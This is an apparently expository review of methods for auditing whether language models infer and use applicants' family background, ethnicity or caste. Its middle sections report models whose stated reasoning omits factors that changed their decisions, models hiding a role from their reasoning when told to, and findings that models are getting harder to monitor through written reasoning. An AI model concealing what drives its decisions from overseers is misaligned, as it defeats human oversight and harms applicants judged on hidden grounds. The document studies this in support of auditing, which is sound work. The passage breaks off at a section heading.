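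The same could happen with promotions. If two people have identical CVs, the one from a poorer family may be more able, having achieved the same things with less help, but may still be less likely to get the next promotion.

Some auditors have used outcomes that are harder to distort, though hiring has few as clear as a patient's survival. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a triage audit that judged changes in priority by what happened to the patients. Homelessness led to harmful changes, while race, language and insurance did not.

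### Warranted weight that is still unlawful or unfair

Even an unbiased reference shows only how well a cue predicts, not whether it is acceptable to use. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Los Angeles public utility could not make female employees pay more into its pension fund than men. The higher charge matched the evidence, since women live longer on average, but it was still sex discrimination.

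In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply a similar distinction to language models that score résumés. They divide the indirect effect of race or gender on a score into a part that passes through qualifications, such as years of experience, and a part that passes through the applicant's name and address. On their reading of American employment law, an employer may be able to defend the first part as a business necessity, but not the second. The second part would count against a model even if names and addresses predicted job performance and the model weighed them perfectly. Yu and colleagues say the details could be sorted in other ways. They record education only by level, so it is unclear whether the name of an expensive school would belong with the qualifications or with the name and address.

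The law can also permit weights that the evidence doesn't support, such as an exaggerated preference for expensive schools in a country where class is not a protected characteristic.

Excess is not always a fault, either. A college may admit poor applicants at a higher rate than their predicted grades support because it wants to widen opportunity, and a model that follows this policy would show excess against a reference based on grades. Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value when they test models, because each needs its own interpretation and remedy. An auditor could not say whether the model had gone too far until the college had decided how much it values wider opportunity.

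## What models infer when asked, and the reasons they give for decisions

The simplest way to find out what a language model infers about a person's family background is to ask it. A researcher can also read the reasons a model gives for a decision and look for any mention of the applicant's background. Both methods take little effort and don't require access to the model's internal states. But a model may be able to identify someone's likely background without using it in a decision, or may use it without mentioning it.

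### Ethnic origin and caste from a name

American researchers who need to estimate people's race from records usually use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. For race r, surname s and place g,

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r).

Suppose half the people with a given surname are Black and half are white, and a county is home to 1% of all Black Americans and 3% of all white Americans. The even odds from the surname become 1 to 3, so a resident with that surname has a 25% chance of being Black.

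Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave language models the same job without any training examples. The prompt contained a name, a county and a list of categories to choose from. The test used 10,000 Florida voters who had reported their own race, 2,500 from each of four groups. Gemini 3 Flash classified 83.8% of them correctly, and BISG 68.2%. The abstract compares 84.7% for the model with 68.2% for BISG, but the first figure comes from a smaller sample of 300 voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%.

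About half of the model's advantage comes from first names, which basic BISG ignores. Given only the surname and county, Gemini's accuracy fell to 76.0%. Dasanaike's later paper, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), compared models with a version of BISG that uses more of the name. That version scored 78.0%, which reduced the best model's lead to about 6 points.

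The gap was widest for Black voters in Florida, of whom Gemini identified 81.7% and BISG 48.8%. In North Carolina, BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and over 65% in the richest, because it treats living in a mostly white area as evidence of being white. Gemini's errors did not rise significantly with neighbourhood income. Removing the county lowered Gemini's accuracy in Florida by one point, so deleting an applicant's address would do little to hide ethnic origin from such a model.

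Outside the United States, accuracy depended on how clearly names mark a group. Among Lebanese voters from seven religious sects, Gemini correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but 12.2% of Roman Catholics, which is no better than guessing.

Models were similarly uneven at inferring caste. Dasanaike asked them to sort Indian names into four official categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and everyone else. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini was right for 74.0% of 300 names from land records in Bihar, but for only 57.0% of 300 village council heads in Rajasthan. It recognised 97.3% of Scheduled Caste names in Bihar, where some of the surnames, such as Paswan and Chamar, are well known, compared with 48.0% in Rajasthan. It did worse on Scheduled Tribe names in Bihar (58.7%) than in Rajasthan (72.0%). Gemini also sorted 129 of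 130 members of India's parliament correctly into Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, but it may already know who these public figures are.

Other models did worse. GLM-4.7 recognised 56% of the Scheduled Caste names from Bihar and 4% of those from Rajasthan. Roy and colleagues found that such surnames had no significant effect on résumé scores, but that result means little for any model that doesn't recognise the surnames.

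Models can also guess at class. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2024) showed that models could infer details such as income from people's ordinary Reddit comments. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which older models stated a person's socio-economic status from little more than race or a name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "lower-class" 12% of the time for a Black person, 4% for a white person, and never for other groups. Such a question has no right answer for one individual, so the results show that models associate race with class, not that they can detect class.

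### Elite surnames in Chile

Abdullah X tested whether a model's association between a surname and class affects its decisions. The study used 30 surnames: ten linked with Santiago's elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status. Like most surnames, these may reflect ancestry as well as class.

To measure association, Abdullah X asked the model about the prestige of the person's university and the type of secondary school they had attended. In the forced version of the question, the model had to divide exactly 100 points among answers ranging from low to high status. In the other version, it could abstain by answering that a surname did not provide enough information.

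The models made decisions about 192 invented profiles of people seeking a university place, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. Each profile had four pieces of legitimate evidence and appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and without a name. Smaller sets of prompts tested rare surnames, names that appeared only in a file's metadata, and instructions that left out the scoring weights. Eight models answered 1,032 prompts each, giving 8,256 responses.

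| Model | Extra high-status points for elite over common surnames, forced | Elite surnames given a status when the model could abstain | Decision effect, elite minus common, in standard deviations | Equivalent within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100% | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100% | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 75% | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0% | −0.049 | No |
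| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0% | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 0% | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5% | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | 0% | −0.034 | No |

All eight models put significantly more points on high status for elite surnames than for rare ones, so rarity does not explain why the models associate elite surnames with high status. The gap between elite and common surnames was also significant for every model except GPT-5.4 Nano.

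A model that abstained could still associate surnames with status. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen abstained whenever they were allowed to, but when forced to answer, they associated elite surnames with high status by a wide margin. Gemini abstained for every common and rare surname but answered for every elite one, so its abstentions alone were enough to separate the elite surnames from the rest. The size of an association also depends on the question. In an earlier exploratory round, which asked only about the prestige of institutions, GPT-5.4 Mini's gap was 16.6 points instead of 40.8.

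For five models, including the three with the strongest associations, the equivalence test ruled out a decision effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations. The estimates for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were too uncertain to rule one out, and their ranges extended further towards a penalty for elite surnames than towards an advantage. Llama showed a small advantage for elite surnames (p = 0.04), but with eight models, at least one would reach that level by chance more than a quarter of the time.

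This is good evidence that a model can strongly associate a surname with privilege and still rate people who have it like anyone else, but much weaker evidence that association and decisions are unrelated in general. Abdullah X reports a correlation of 0.201 between the strength of a model's association and its decision effect (p = 0.633). With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

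Even the sign of the correlation depends on the units. Abdullah X used raw scores, although DeepSeek and Llama scored applicants on a very different scale from the other models. With the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is about −0.19. A finer comparison, across 80 surname-model pairs, also found almost no correlation (0.065). But nearly all the decision effects are close to zero, so there is very little variation for an association to predict.

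The design of the decision tasks may also have limited the effect of surnames. The main prompts stated how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so a model could nearly calculate the score. Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.996 with the intended ranking. The prompts without stated weights are closer to how an employer reads a cover letter. In those, Mistral favoured elite surnames by about one point, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

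Abdullah X planned to repeat some of the runs, translate the prompts into English and try a second provider for one model, but did not run these checks because spending had already reached $7.10, above the $6.75 limit set for them.

Qwen's results show why a test needs to compare names with each other and not just with a blank. It scored the same applicants 2.7 points lower with an elite surname than with no name, 3.3 points lower with a common surname, and 5.8 points lower with a rare one. Elite surnames lowered the score least, but a test that compared them only with a blank would seem to show a penalty for privilege.

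### Finding factors that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text described an applicant as coming from a wealthy family and treated that as an advantage, an auditor could read it there. But a factor can change decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) call this an unverbalised bias in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where "bias" means any systematic effect of a factor on decisions, whether or not it is justified.

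Their method needs no list of suspected factors. It works in five steps:

1. **Propose factors.** One language model reads 30 sample files and suggests factors that might influence a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. **Write pairs.** A second model writes two versions of each file that differ in the factor. A third looks for unintended differences, and the method drops a factor if more than a quarter of its pairs fail this check.
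3. **Discard the obvious.** The tested model decides on the original files. If its reasoning cites a factor in more than 30% of them, the method drops that factor.
4. **Look for flips.** The tested model decides on both versions of a growing number of files. McNemar's test shows whether the flips favour one version, with a threshold that gets stricter the more factors there are.
5. **Check the reasons.** For each pair in which the decision flipped, another model checks whether the reasoning gives the factor as a justification.

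A factor counts as unverbalised if it passes the test in step 4 and

(1/|D|) Σ V(x) ≤ 0.3,

where D is the set of flipped pairs, and V(x) is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the factor and 0 if neither does. Repeating a fact from the file doesn't count as citing it.

In the invented test of 1,000 pairs, swapping an expensive school for an ordinary one flipped 60 decisions. The school would meet the last condition if the reasoning cited it in 18 or fewer of those 60 pairs. It would still fail step 4, because with 100 factors under test each needs a p-value below 0.0005, and the split of 40 flips in one direction and 20 in the other gave 0.01. At its usual sample sizes, the method reliably detects effects of about 4 to 5 percentage points, so it can miss smaller ones.

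Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 cases they told it to hide the preference, and the method detected 34 of these. In another 40 they told it to state the preference openly, and the method correctly excluded all of them. The weakest part of the method is the model that reads the reasoning, which agreed with human readers on 84% of 100 samples. Its mistakes were more often reporting a justification where the human readers found none.

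### What the reasoning left out

The main experiment covered seven models and three tasks: choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. It found 52 unverbalised effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. Some of these effects involve the same factor, since the method might signal gender through pronouns in one test and first names in another. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks had already found hiring effects in the same directions by testing factors they chose themselves.

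In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

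That last figure probably overstates how often the reasoning omitted religion's influence. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, at a setting that lets answers vary, so some decisions flipped by chance, not because of religion. The reported effect and p-value imply about 355 flips, roughly 224 in favour of minority religions and 131 against. If chance flips were evenly divided between the two directions, religion caused only about 93 of the 355. The reasoning cited religion in about 44 flips, which could be nearly half of those that religion caused.

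Claude's response to ethnicity in loan applications is a clearer case of concealment. Describing an applicant as a member of an ethnic minority raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points over 1,490 pairs of applications. By the same calculation, about 150 decisions flipped, perhaps 90 of them because of ethnicity, and Claude's reasoning cited ethnicity in only two or three. In one of these pairs, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude described the income as suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when the application said he was Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when it said he was African American.

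### Whether class was among the hidden factors

Ethnic origin appears in the results for all three tasks. In admissions, for instance, four models favoured applicants with minority-sounding names over those with white-sounding ones by 2.9 to 5.8 points. But none of the reported effects involves parents' income, education or occupation, first-generation status, or the kind of school an applicant attended.

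That absence is weak evidence that class had no effect. The method is designed to find factors that the reasoning leaves out, and models often mention class when they judge admissions. Nghiem and colleagues found that first-generation status and fee waivers each came up in well over 30% of models' explanations for admissions decisions. If the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested behaved similarly, the method would have dropped both factors at step 3, however large their effects. In admissions, that step alone removed 62 to 69 of the 79 factors, depending on the model.

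The method never tested school prestige in hiring because only 55% of the pairs written to test it were acceptable. The model that wrote the pairs gave one candidate a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other an associate degree, a shorter qualification, from a community college. The published tables list only factors that had an unverbalised effect in at least one model, so they don't show whether the method ever proposed parents' education or income.

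Arcuschin and colleagues found that the models they tried for checking reasoning tend to miss mentions of first-generation status. These misses can't explain why class is absent from the results, because they would make a class factor look more hidden than it was.

Two of the other effects may be related to class. In the loan task, three models preferred applications in flawless English to ones with frequent errors, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Two models preferred formal wording to casual wording, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Parents' education and a family's migration history influence how people write, so these preferences could disadvantage some of the applicants whom models favour when a file states their ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues did not test whether the models inferred anything about family from the writing.

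The same factor can affect decisions in two tasks but be mentioned in the reasoning for only one of them. Good English raised the interview rate in hiring by 21.5 points, far more than it affected loan decisions, but the hiring reasoning cited it 79% of the time. Communication skills are a more acceptable reason for choosing whom to interview than grammar is for deciding on a loan. Living in the employer's city instead of a distant country also raised the interview rate, by 20 points, and the reasoning discussed distance every time.

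A model's stated reason can mention a proxy without showing whether family background affected the decision. For example, a model might write that an applicant attended a rigorous school, which could have counted as a sign of good teaching or of wealthy parents. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't recognise reasons that name a proxy instead of the group it tracks. This is less of a problem for surnames, because a surname is hardly a qualification and citing one would do little to justify a decision.

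### How much a clean explanation is worth

When an explanation mentions family background, it can be direct evidence that the model made the inference while reading the file. Grok 4.1 Fast made such remarks more often than any other model tested. In one admissions case, it described an applicant called Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and added that this brought diversity. On the same racial factor, Grok's reasoning cited race for 67.5% of unaltered applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1's decisions also shifted in favour of minority applicants. Nor does a remark prove that the inference affected the decision. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and then dismissed it as irrelevant.

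An explanation that doesn't mention family background is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how often the model mentions background when it did affect the decision. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that family background influenced a particular rejection, and that the model never cites background when it played no part. If the model cites it in two-thirds of the cases where it did play a part, an explanation that omits it lowers the auditor's estimate from 10% to about 3.6%. If the model cites it in only 3% of those cases, roughly the upper limit for Claude and ethnicity, the estimate barely falls, to 9.7%.

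An auditor can measure that citation rate only with matched-pair tests, and would need to run them separately for each model, task and factor. Those tests already show whether the factor changes decisions.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make it more open about what influences its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, with a more conventional model built on the same base. On loans, each model's explanations mentioned about 97% of the factors that significantly changed its decisions, and each model had three unverbalised effects. The 97% counts in favour of explanations, which evidently cover most of what moves a decision. But an auditor reads them to find the other 3%, since a lender can usually see without them that debt and income matter.

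Models can also leave a factor out of their stated reasoning when told to. In another experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether it agreed with political statements and told it to answer as a Republican. Its reasoning mentioned the role 18% of the time. When they also told it to hide the role, the mentions stopped, but its rate of agreement still differed from its usual rate by 23 percentage points.

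Newer models may make written reasoning even less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Researchers at OpenAI expect the trend to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

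None of these tests involved judgments about applicants, and the change may matter less for such judgments than it seems. Linking an elite surname with a wealthy family takes one step, far less reasoning than 40 minutes of mathematics. Much older models could do it without writing anything down, so written reasoning was never a dependable record of such inferences.

Explanations are more useful when an auditor reads them in pairs. Neither of the two accounts of the janitor's loan mentions race as a reason, and either might persuade a reviewer who saw it alone. But one treats the janitor's income as a sign of fraud, and the other treats the same income as a strength. An auditor who finds many such reversals can see which facts the model reinterprets when the cue changes, even if the reasoning never mentions the cue.

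## Reading inferred background from a model's internal states

Even if a model writes nothing about an applicant's family, any inference about it that affects the model's decision must leave some trace in the model's activations. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from the activations. Probing requires access to the activations, which outside researchers have for open-weight models but not for closed systems such as Claude or GPT.

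### How to make a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model registers that an applicant's parents are professionals. The auditor collects a few thousand texts labelled with the parents' occupations, runs each one through the model and saves the activations. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from 2023, each layer produces 5,120 numbers for every token, meaning a word or part of a word. Write x for those numbers at one token and one layer. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

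p = σ(θ · x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)).

Fitting the probe means finding weights θ that bring p close to 1 for applicants with professional parents and close to 0 for the rest. The auditor fits a separate probe at each layer and tests each one on new texts, because with 5,120 weights and only 1,000 training texts, a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random.

The choice of token matters because chatbots of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations at a surname on the first line can't reflect a school on the last line. Auditors therefore often use the last token, which comes after the whole file. Some researchers average the activations over all tokens instead, which gives individual words more influence on the result.

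The layer matters too, because early layers stay close to the words and later ones hold more of what the model has inferred. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict real authors' age and gender from the internal states of older language models. They mostly found this information in the later layers, though some datasets showed the opposite. An auditor who tries every layer should choose the best one on one set of texts and report its accuracy on another, because the best of, say, 40 results will be partly due to luck.

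The kind of writing also made a large difference. With one of the models, Lauscher and colleagues could read gender with an F1 score of about 81% from the Facebook posts of public figures, but only 57% from those of members of Congress. Cover letters are probably more like the posts of members of Congress.

### Probes for a user's status

The best-known probes for socio-economic status come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted to show chatbot users what the system had inferred about them. They had no real conversations labelled with the users' status, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate both sides of 3,000 conversations, with each user labelled as lower, middle or upper class. GPT-4 classified the users without seeing the labels and matched 95% of them.

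Chen and colleagues appended the beginning of a chatbot reply, "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", to each conversation and trained a probe on the model's internal state at the last token. The probe on the best layer classified 97% of unseen conversations correctly. Equivalent probes scored 98% for age, 94% for gender and 96% for education.

Adding the sentence practically amounts to asking the model to make the inference, so a probe there could detect something the model would not otherwise have inferred. Chen and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added, and these scored 95% for status. This position is more useful for auditing decisions, because models that score CVs aren't first asked to guess the applicant's class.

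Chen and colleagues' probes measured the user's own status, which may differ from that of the family the user grew up in. They also tested the system on 19 real people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. They did not ask the participants about their socio-economic status, so there is no figure for real users to compare with the 97%.

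### What word counts can do

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the same conversations as the probes, but without a language model. The classifiers used only how often each word, pair of words and short string of letters occurred. They did almost exactly as well as the probes, so the probes' 97% accuracy is not by itself strong evidence that the model represents class.

| Attribute | Word and letter counts (95% interval) | Probe after the added sentence | Probe after the user's message |
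|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Garg calls the score from simple features of the input the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input, and the headroom is the distance between the two. A probe can show that the model has added something, through its general knowledge or its own computation, only by scoring within the headroom. For an attribute measured on a continuous scale, the floor is

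ρ²(O) = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where T is the attribute, O is the simple description of the input, and Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once O is known. The ceiling ρ²(I) has the same form with the full input I in place of O. If the probe explains a share R² of the variation in the attribute, the share of the headroom it recovers is

U = (R² − ρ²(O)) / (ρ²(I) − ρ²(O)).

For categories such as lower, middle and upper class, Garg uses accuracy instead of R² and sets the ceiling to 1 because the true ceiling is unknown. With the rounded figures for status, U = (0.97 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0.25. Garg reports 0.14, which the formula gives if the floor is 0.965. Across the floor's 95% interval, U ranges from 0.4 to −0.5. The gap between the floor and the ceiling is so small that the normalised score is nearly meaningless here, and Garg recommends comparing the raw scores instead.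 On 600 test conversations, the word counts would make about 21 mistakes and the probe about 18.

When Garg trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy for status was 0.90, compared with 0.97 when it was trained and tested on Llama's alone. Some of the wording that indicated status therefore had nothing to do with class, and apparently came from each model's own way of portraying a rich or a poor person.

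Garg cautions that the high accuracies don't establish whether the model represents a user's class, because the invented users were designed to reveal their status in the text. Settling the question would require texts whose wording doesn't reveal the user's class.

The same method has supported other claims about what models represent. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read the location of a named place from Llama-2's activations. For places around the world, spelling alone explained 61% of the variation in location, while the probes explained 88% to 91%, which is at least 70% of the improvement possible over spelling. For places within New York City, the probes did no better than spelling.

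For family background, an accuracy ceiling of 100% would usually be far too high. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 200 came from rich families, and one expensive school appeared on the files of 60 rich applicants and 16 others. Always guessing "not rich" is right 80% of the time. With no information except whether each applicant went to that school, the best strategy is to guess "rich" for those 76 and "not rich" for everyone else, which is right 84.4% of the time. A probe with 84% accuracy would therefore be close to the best possible, though it sounds much worse than one with 97%. But a word-count classifier whose training data included the school's name would also reach 84.4%, so the probe could not beat it.

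### Real users give less away

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 real chatbot conversations, in which people weren't trying to make their class obvious. The participants had described themselves in surveys. The researchers trained probes on the last token at every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each probe only on people whose conversations weren't in its training data.

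In the larger dataset, Gemma's probes mostly beat guessing in the later layers, but their macro F1 scores generally stayed below 0.3. Across both models and datasets, the best scores were around 0.4, or 0.7 when the probe only had to distinguish two equal-sized groups. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to read. None of the attributes concerned the participants' parents.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 97% accuracy for invented users, because macro F1 gives every group equal weight, however small. If 60% of people belong to the largest of five groups, always guessing that group is right 60% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 0.15. The results for real users are still clearly much weaker. Asking directly didn't help much. Neplenbroek and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi K2.6, guess the participants' education, and it scored 33%, the same as random guessing.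 Always choosing the most common level would have scored 60%.

Earlier conversations can affect a model's advice. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put real conversations before standard questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries. For some groups and subjects, Llama 3 and Qwen3 changed their answers significantly on more than half of the questions. Both models were more likely to tell users from most non-white groups to see a doctor, and both recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users. Qwen3's legal answers favoured Black users more often than white users, and users of mixed ethnicity less often.

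Most of these shifts were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues measured changes in the probability of "yes" or "no", and chose medical and legal questions on which each model was unsure so that small effects could be detected. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the answers the models gave, and found that no two groups got different answers to more than 2.5 questions in 50. Education, the attribute closest to class, was among those that made the least difference.

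The study by Kearney and colleagues can't separate the effects of writing style and subject matter, although its title attributes the changes to the way people talk. The models saw whole conversations, in which some people may have stated their age or ethnicity. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared many features of the conversations and found that topics generally predicted the advice best. Llama recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after one about a tight budget or a job search.

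A topic can act as a proxy when different groups tend to talk about different things. Younger participants discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. The model doesn't need to infer anyone's age for this to happen. Similarly, a model might score an applicant higher because a cover letter mentions skiing in the Alps, without inferring anything about the applicant's parents. A matched-pair test would detect that effect, but a probe for family background might find nothing.

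However, topics explain only part of the differences between groups. Adding them to the regressions reduced the influence of participants' characteristics by a median of 14%. The effects of topics were clearest in the dataset where the researchers supplied most of the opening messages. That makes it more likely that the topics themselves caused the changes, but an assigned topic reveals little about the person.

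### Checking what a probe has learned

A model has to keep track of a school's name to process a file. If its activations encode the name, and expensive schools are common among the rich applicants in the probe's training data, a probe can learn to infer from the name that an applicant is rich, even if the model never made that inference.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A slightly more complex probe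 scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the added complexity mainly helped it memorise words. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

An auditor could build a control task from surnames by giving each one a random class label and keeping it fixed across files. If a probe learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success with familiar surnames is weak evidence that the model has inferred class. Accuracy on the random labels depends on how clearly the activations encode each word, as well as on the probe's own abilities. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights.

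Shuffling the labels checks for a different problem, information leaking from the training files to the test files. The auditor randomly reassigns the labels among whole files and fits the probe again, so the same surname may be labelled rich in one file and poor in the next. Accuracy on new files should then be no better than guessing. If it is better, there is probably a leak, perhaps because both sets contain versions of the same CV. Repeating the shuffle several hundred times also shows how high a score can get by luck.

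Neither check would have exposed the problem with the invented conversations, because the giveaway wording really did correlate with the labels. The auditor also has to test the probe on held-out cues, which convey the same information in words that weren't in the probe's training data. Garg gives an example from earlier research on whether models represent truth. The researchers trained probes on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. Garg's word-count classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while the probes were right 97% of the time, so shared wording can't explain the probes' accuracy.

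Probes for personal attributes have done less well on such tests. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on requests that began with an explicit clue about the user. With Llama 3.1, these probes had a macro F1 of 0.99 on similar requests but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred better, scoring 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on requests with explicit clues.

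Llama labeled the natural conversations by answering multiple-choice questions about each user, and its answers may have been wrong. Using these labels is partly an advantage for an audit, because a model that wrongly infers that an applicant is rich can still treat them as rich. But forcing the model to answer can also bring out an association that it would not otherwise have applied to the person, as in the surname study by Abdullah X.

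Stated and implied attributes may also leave different traces inside a model. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained separate probes on hospital notes that stated a patient's race and notes that only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. They then found the words in the model's vocabulary that were closest to each probe's weights. The probes for stated race matched words such as "Asian" and "African". The probes for hints matched countries, and the one for white patients matched Russia because Russian was the language mentioned most often in those patients' notes. A probe that seems to detect a broad category may instead detect the examples that were common in its training data.

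### A probe test for family background

The obvious way to apply these methods to family background is to train a probe on files that state a parent's occupation and test it on files that contain only a proxy.

1. **Write the training files.** Take several hundred CVs and add a sentence about a parent's job to each. Use many occupations, from surgeon and judge to cleaner and farm labourer, and vary the wording.
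2. **Fit the probe.** Record the activations at the last token before the model gives its score, and fit a probe at each layer. Choose the layer using occupations that were not in the training files.
3. **Test it on proxies.** Remove every mention of parents. Give each file an expensive school in one version and an ordinary one in the other, and see which version the probe rates as more privileged. Do the same with surnames and with addresses.
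4. **Compute the floor.** Train a word-count classifier on the same files and run it on the same pairs. It should do no better than chance, since the words that gave the answer in training are gone.

The number of different schools matters more than the number of files. If the expensive school gets the higher rating in 15 of 20 pairs of schools, that is fairly good evidence, since 15 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Testing one pair of schools in 1,000 files would show only how the probe responds to those two names.

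The test also needs controls for explanations unrelated to parents. The probe might respond to the word "surgeon" itself, so some training files should say that the applicant's neighbour or former manager is a surgeon, with the label still based on the parent. The probe might also respond to prestige of any kind, in which case it would react to an award that the applicant won without family help. Surnames need the same control for rarity as in a matched-pair test, and a separate probe for ethnic origin.

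No published study appears to have done this for family background. Holmov and colleagues come closest to the transfer test. Hu and colleagues compare stated attributes with proxies, but for race and with separate probes. If a probe trained on parents' jobs also worked on schools and surnames, that would be good evidence that the model links these cues to something they share. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might not make the inference, or it might represent a stated occupation and an implied one differently. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gives another reason to expect uneven results, because cues for the same group differ in how strongly they prompt a model to infer the group and in what other information they add to the text.

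### Information that a model holds but may not use

Even a successful test would not show whether the inference affects the applicant's score. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes tests with artificial data in which probes could read a property with high accuracy even though it was irrelevant to the task the model had learned. Models keep a lot of information about a text that has no bearing on their answer. Similarly, the Chilean surname study, which looked only at outputs, found models that strongly associated surnames with status but rated the applicants alike.

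There is some evidence that probe readings are connected with the model's behaviour. In the small trial by Chen and colleagues, one man's dashboard showed that the chatbot had taken him for a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. They saw several cases like this, in which the probe's reading was wrong about the person but still predicted how the chatbot would treat them. However, the wording of a request could have separately produced both the reading and the suggestions. To tell whether the inference itself affects the answer, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

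## Editing internal states to test whether the inference is used

Suppose a model scores applicants from an expensive school five points higher than others. If the gap disappears when researchers remove information about family wealth from the model's activations, the model was probably using that information. Researchers call this kind of intervention activation editing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. They found that a probe's high accuracy in detecting a property did not mean that the model used it.

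*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) gives four conditions for a convincing test of whether a model uses a piece of information. The activations must contain the information, and removing it must change the model's behaviour. That change must be larger than the change caused by removing the same amount of random information, and putting the information back should roughly restore the original behaviour.

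### Adding, deleting and neutralising

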